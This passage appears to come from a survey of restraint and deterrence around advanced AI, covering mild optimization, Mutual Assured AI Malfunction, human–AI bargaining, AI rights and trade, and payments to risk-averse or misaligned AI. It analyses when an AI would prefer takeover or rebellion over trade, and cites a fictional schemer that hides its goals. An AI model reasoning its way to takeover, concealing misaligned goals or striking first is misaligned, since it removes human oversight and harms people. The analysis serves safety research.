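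An exact target does not guarantee mild behavior. The designers warn that an agent told to restore the Earth's average temperature could do so, on average, by randomly causing either an ice age or runaway warming. An agent with a 95% target could meet it by building a maximizer 95% of the time. The designers respond that many policies usually meet an exact target, while very few maximize anything. This leaves the agent free to choose policies that are less extreme or change the world less.

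Critics of mild optimization also argue that such an agent would lose to a maximizer with equal abilities and resources in a contest such as economic competition. This is hard to dispute when the contest is zero-sum, but less certain in bargaining, as the satisficer with a fixed standard shows.

One reply is that searching for the best possible plan is a poor way to compete. The search takes a lot of computing and tends to pick plans whose value the agent has overestimated, so an agent that stops at a good plan may act sooner and make fewer mistakes. But a rival with unlimited aims can stop searching early too, so this reply supports limiting the search more than limiting the aims. Stopping early also doesn't ensure that the agent overlooks the dangerous plans.

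SatisfIA's guarantee depends on the agent correctly predicting how the world will respond, and an adversary may try to prevent correct predictions. Suppose a rival empties the apple market one day in five. Even if the agent buys two packs whenever it can, it averages only 4.8 apples, so it cannot reach its target of 5. It must then accept less or do something about the rival.

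## Could restraint survive if advanced AI made power very unequal?

An agent that can overpower its rivals has less reason to bargain with them, and advanced AI might create such agents. One state could gain an overwhelming lead over the others, or AI systems could become stronger than the people who built them. States can already deter each other with nuclear weapons. People control the electricity, chips and data centers that AI systems need, but they might lose that control.

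### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider what states would do if a rival were close to building superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might develop weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. Its rivals would have little reason to believe a promise not to use these weapons, and this commitment problem would give them a reason to act first.

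Hendrycks and colleagues expect the rivals to respond with sabotage and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The sabotage would begin covertly and could escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centers and wider hostilities. If every state expects this response, none should try for dominance.

MAIM requires data centers that are vulnerable to attack, whereas nuclear deterrence requires weapons that can survive one. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Because MAIM aims to prevent a project from succeeding, it needs no second-strike capability and can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. But it works only as long as sabotage remains effective. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks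 and other sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

### What rivals could see

Satellites can find large data centers as easily as spy planes found the missile sites in Cuba, but they can't show what the AI systems inside can do. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a new algorithm may matter as much as the number of chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost far less to develop than leading American ones. Spies would also have to watch many laboratories at once, and a government could use what they found to speed up its own project.

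False alarms could outnumber correct ones. Suppose a rival makes a bid for dominance in 5% of years, and spies detect 80% of these bids but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Over 1,000 years, they would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. Waiting for better evidence is risky too, because the rival might succeed in the meantime. Arnold fears that each side might strike because it expects the other to, as in Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

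Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem and that the inspections and talks they recommend would reduce it. This is a good answer if frightened states would attack anyway. But if most would otherwise hesitate, preparing them to sabotage each other makes false alarms more dangerous.

It is also hard to set a threshold for responding, because an AI project becomes threatening gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja would set the threshold at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), thinks this is too late, since rivals might have very little time left to respond. A state could also automate slightly more of its research each month, so that rivals never have an obvious moment to act.

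Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, and they argue that vague limits can deter. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. That is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons for holding back. Schelling's comparison of "no gas" with "some gas" suggests that states would struggle to settle on a limit of degree without talking. Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at advanced chip manufacturing or large concentrations of computing power. These are easier to monitor, but limiting them would delay some of AI's benefits.

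### Whether sabotage would be enough

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and an attack would probably miss some of their hardware.

Suppose a state gains 100 points if it achieves dominance, loses 10 if rivals sabotage its attempt, and scores 0 if it gives up. Trying is its better choice unless the chance of sabotage is above 91%. If rivals also threaten to attack other targets, so that it loses 100 points if it fails, a chance above 50% is enough to deter it. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would probably need these broader threats, which bring a greater risk of war.

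Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) further object, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a state that halts its program loses it just as surely as a state whose program is sabotaged. If giving up also loses the state 10 points in the example, trying is better however small the chance of success. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and answer that the threat of sabotage can be useful even when it doesn't stop the race, because it can steer a state away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection. A state may also lose less by giving up than the objection assumes if its rival agrees to stop too.

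In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the chance that such sabotage or the threat of it will hold back the United States. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone has superintelligence. He puts the chance that China will then delay the American project by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States will back down if that happens at 60% too. The product is about 25%. This result is sensitive to his guesses, since 80% for each step would give 51%.

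Delaney doubts that a promise of restraint could bind the United States once it was dominant, because other countries could no longer pressure it. One possible solution is to build the promise into the AI. Developers could train it to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor AI that lacks the same safeguard. China would still need a way to check that they had trained it this way.

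He also points out that if a few dozen Chinese warheads survived, even a dominant United States would put its own cities at risk by attacking China. The case for MAIM therefore depends heavily on whether rivals expect superintelligence to defeat nuclear deterrence. If they don't, they have much less reason to sabotage its development.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have proposed less threatening approaches. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, drawing on what stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favors mutual restraint and reassurance as well as resilience.

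States could also agree to share the gains before anyone knows who will win, as Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests. If a share x of the world's resources is worth √x to each of two equal rivals, a guaranteed half is worth 0.71, while an even chance of all or nothing is worth 0.5, so both would sign. But the winner would later prefer to keep everything, so the agreement must still be enforceable after one side has won.

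### Bargaining with AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein (2025) applies the bargaining model of war to people and AI systems. He argues that the two sides would be especially likely to fail to reach a settlement that both would prefer to fighting.

One reason restraint might fail is that people find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to understand how they work. Suppose people think an AI has a 10% chance of winning a war, the AI thinks its chance is 50%, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of what is at stake by fighting. People would concede at most 20%, but the AI would demand at least 40%, so no offer would satisfy both.

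Sudden improvements in AI could also create commitment problems, since a settlement that suits both sides today may not suit a much stronger AI next year. People and AI systems may lack shared focal points that could keep a conflict limited. Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities and a cap on how fast they improve.

His analysis depends heavily on the assumption that AI has broadly human abilities. A commenter on his LessWrong post, *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, objected that a vastly superior AI would be more like a hurricane than a rival, and so impossible to negotiate with. The bargaining model doesn't quite support this, because a very strong AI could still bargain. But if it could win with almost no losses, it would have no reason to leave people more than a tiny share.

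### Would trade keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a legal remedy in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They start with a single encounter in which people and a moderately powerful AI can attack or ignore each other. The payoffs make this a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both attack. Giving the AI a right not to be harmed would change little, because it would expect people to violate that right when they felt threatened.

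Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for certain harms, as corporations can. An AI could then sell its work in many small deals, so neither side would risk much in any one deal and both would have future deals to lose. They conclude that peace could last because trade would benefit both sides far more than war would.

That conclusion depends on what the AI could gain by taking over. Suppose trade brings it 4 points a round, control of everything would bring it 6, and a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. Leaving aside the damage from fighting, it does better by trading if its chance of a successful takeover is below 67%. If robots could replace human workers, control might be worth 12 points a round, and the threshold would fall to 33%.

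People might still have something to sell to an AI that was better than them at everything. Suppose that in an hour the AI can write 100 programs or repair 10 machines, while a person can write one program or repair one machine. If the person repairs a machine, the AI saves six minutes, enough to write 10 programs, so it could pay the person the value of five programs and both would gain. Economists call this comparative advantage. But it shows only that the AI would do better by trading with people than by ignoring them. If the AI could use the person's land and electricity to write 20 more programs an hour, it would gain more by taking those resources than by trading.

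As long as AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, people can withhold them. Legal rights protect people less as the gap in power between them and AI systems grows. A court can make a corporation pay its debts because the government behind the court is stronger than the corporation, and that government would also have to be stronger than an AI to enforce a ruling against it.

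Trade could break down before the AI became dominant. In Benoît and Krishna's game, players who knew that future cooperation would eventually be worth too little stopped cooperating from the start. If people expect an AI to outgrow its need for them, they have a reason to shut it down early, and the AI has a reason to strike first. The proposal therefore works best if the AI's power stays moderate, or if neither side can tell when the trade will stop being worthwhile.

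### Paying AI systems that want little

Developers might do better to make deals before an AI becomes powerful. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying misaligned AIs to reveal their goals and help with safety research. In its fictional example, an AI called CoCo-Q has goals its developers never intended but is too weak to take over. It keeps quiet, and in December 2028 its developers deploy a more capable successor that eventually takes over. But a commenter on the proposal pointed out that an AI like CoCo-Q might have no convincing way to prove that it is misaligned.

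The price depends on the AI's preferences. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends training AI systems to have steeply concave utility for resources. In its main example, having w dollars is worth 1 − e^(−0.01w) to the AI, so $100 is worth 0.63, $400 is worth 0.98, and no sum is worth more than 1.

Suppose a successful rebellion would give the AI the whole universe, and a failed one would leave it with nothing. The table compares the payment this AI would need with the payment a risk-neutral AI would need. A risk-neutral AI values a gamble at its average payoff. The second row is Thornley and MacAskill's example, and the other rows use the same formula.

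| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that people pay as promised | Offer to the risk-averse AI | Offer to the risk-neutral AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 90% | $82 | 56% of the universe |
| **50%** | 51% | $394 | 98% of the universe |
| **95%** | 99% | $321 | 96% of the universe |
| **99%** | 95% | no offer is enough | no offer is enough |

Spread over time, $394 comes to about 10 cents a day. People can keep peace with an AI that has limited wants for very little money, but only while the AI thinks they are more likely to pay than it is to win a rebellion. In the last row, rebellion is the safer way to get even a small amount. The AI would then take extreme measures to be a little surer of a modest result, like the machine that wanted one pink car.

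Thornley and MacAskill accept that their plan fails with an AI that is nearly certain to succeed in taking over. They hope to pay earlier AIs to help align later ones. An earlier AI might doubt that a takeover would succeed, because any apparent opportunity could be a test.

The AI must also trust the offer, even though people control most of what it sees and often test AI systems with fake offers. Thornley and MacAskill therefore want developers to pay what they promise and build a public record of doing so. A charitable trust or legal rights for AI systems could also make the offers more credible. A good reputation would also help keep outsiders from hiring the AI. If the AI thought its developers were 51% likely to pay it $394, it would turn down a 50% chance of getting the whole universe from anyone else.

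Too much caution would cause a different problem. An AI that cared only about getting some money, however little, might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success rather than accept a 51% chance of $394.

### Can training make AI systems cautious enough?

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues tried to train this degree of caution into four models. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained each model to behave as if it were always following it. The model was supposed to choose a guaranteed $40 over an even chance of $100, but a 75% chance of $600 over a guaranteed $5.

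The results varied by model. When the researchers changed the question format, the best versions of two Qwen models chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on example questions. With two Gemma models, training on examples worked at least as well. One Gemma model became too cautious, refusing every favorable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of caution. All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, which could make promises of later payment less effective.

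Models without this training are much less cautious. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of a gamble's average value for certainty at the lowest stakes and about 15% at $10 million. At 15%, a model would take $4.25 million over an even chance of $10 million. Thornley and MacAskill describe a much bolder AI, which would need about $3.94 million to cooperate in the second row of the table, but by their formula even that AI would accept about $690,000 instead of an even chance of $10 million. Researchers can test models with larger hypothetical sums, but they can't safely offer one a real chance to take over the world.
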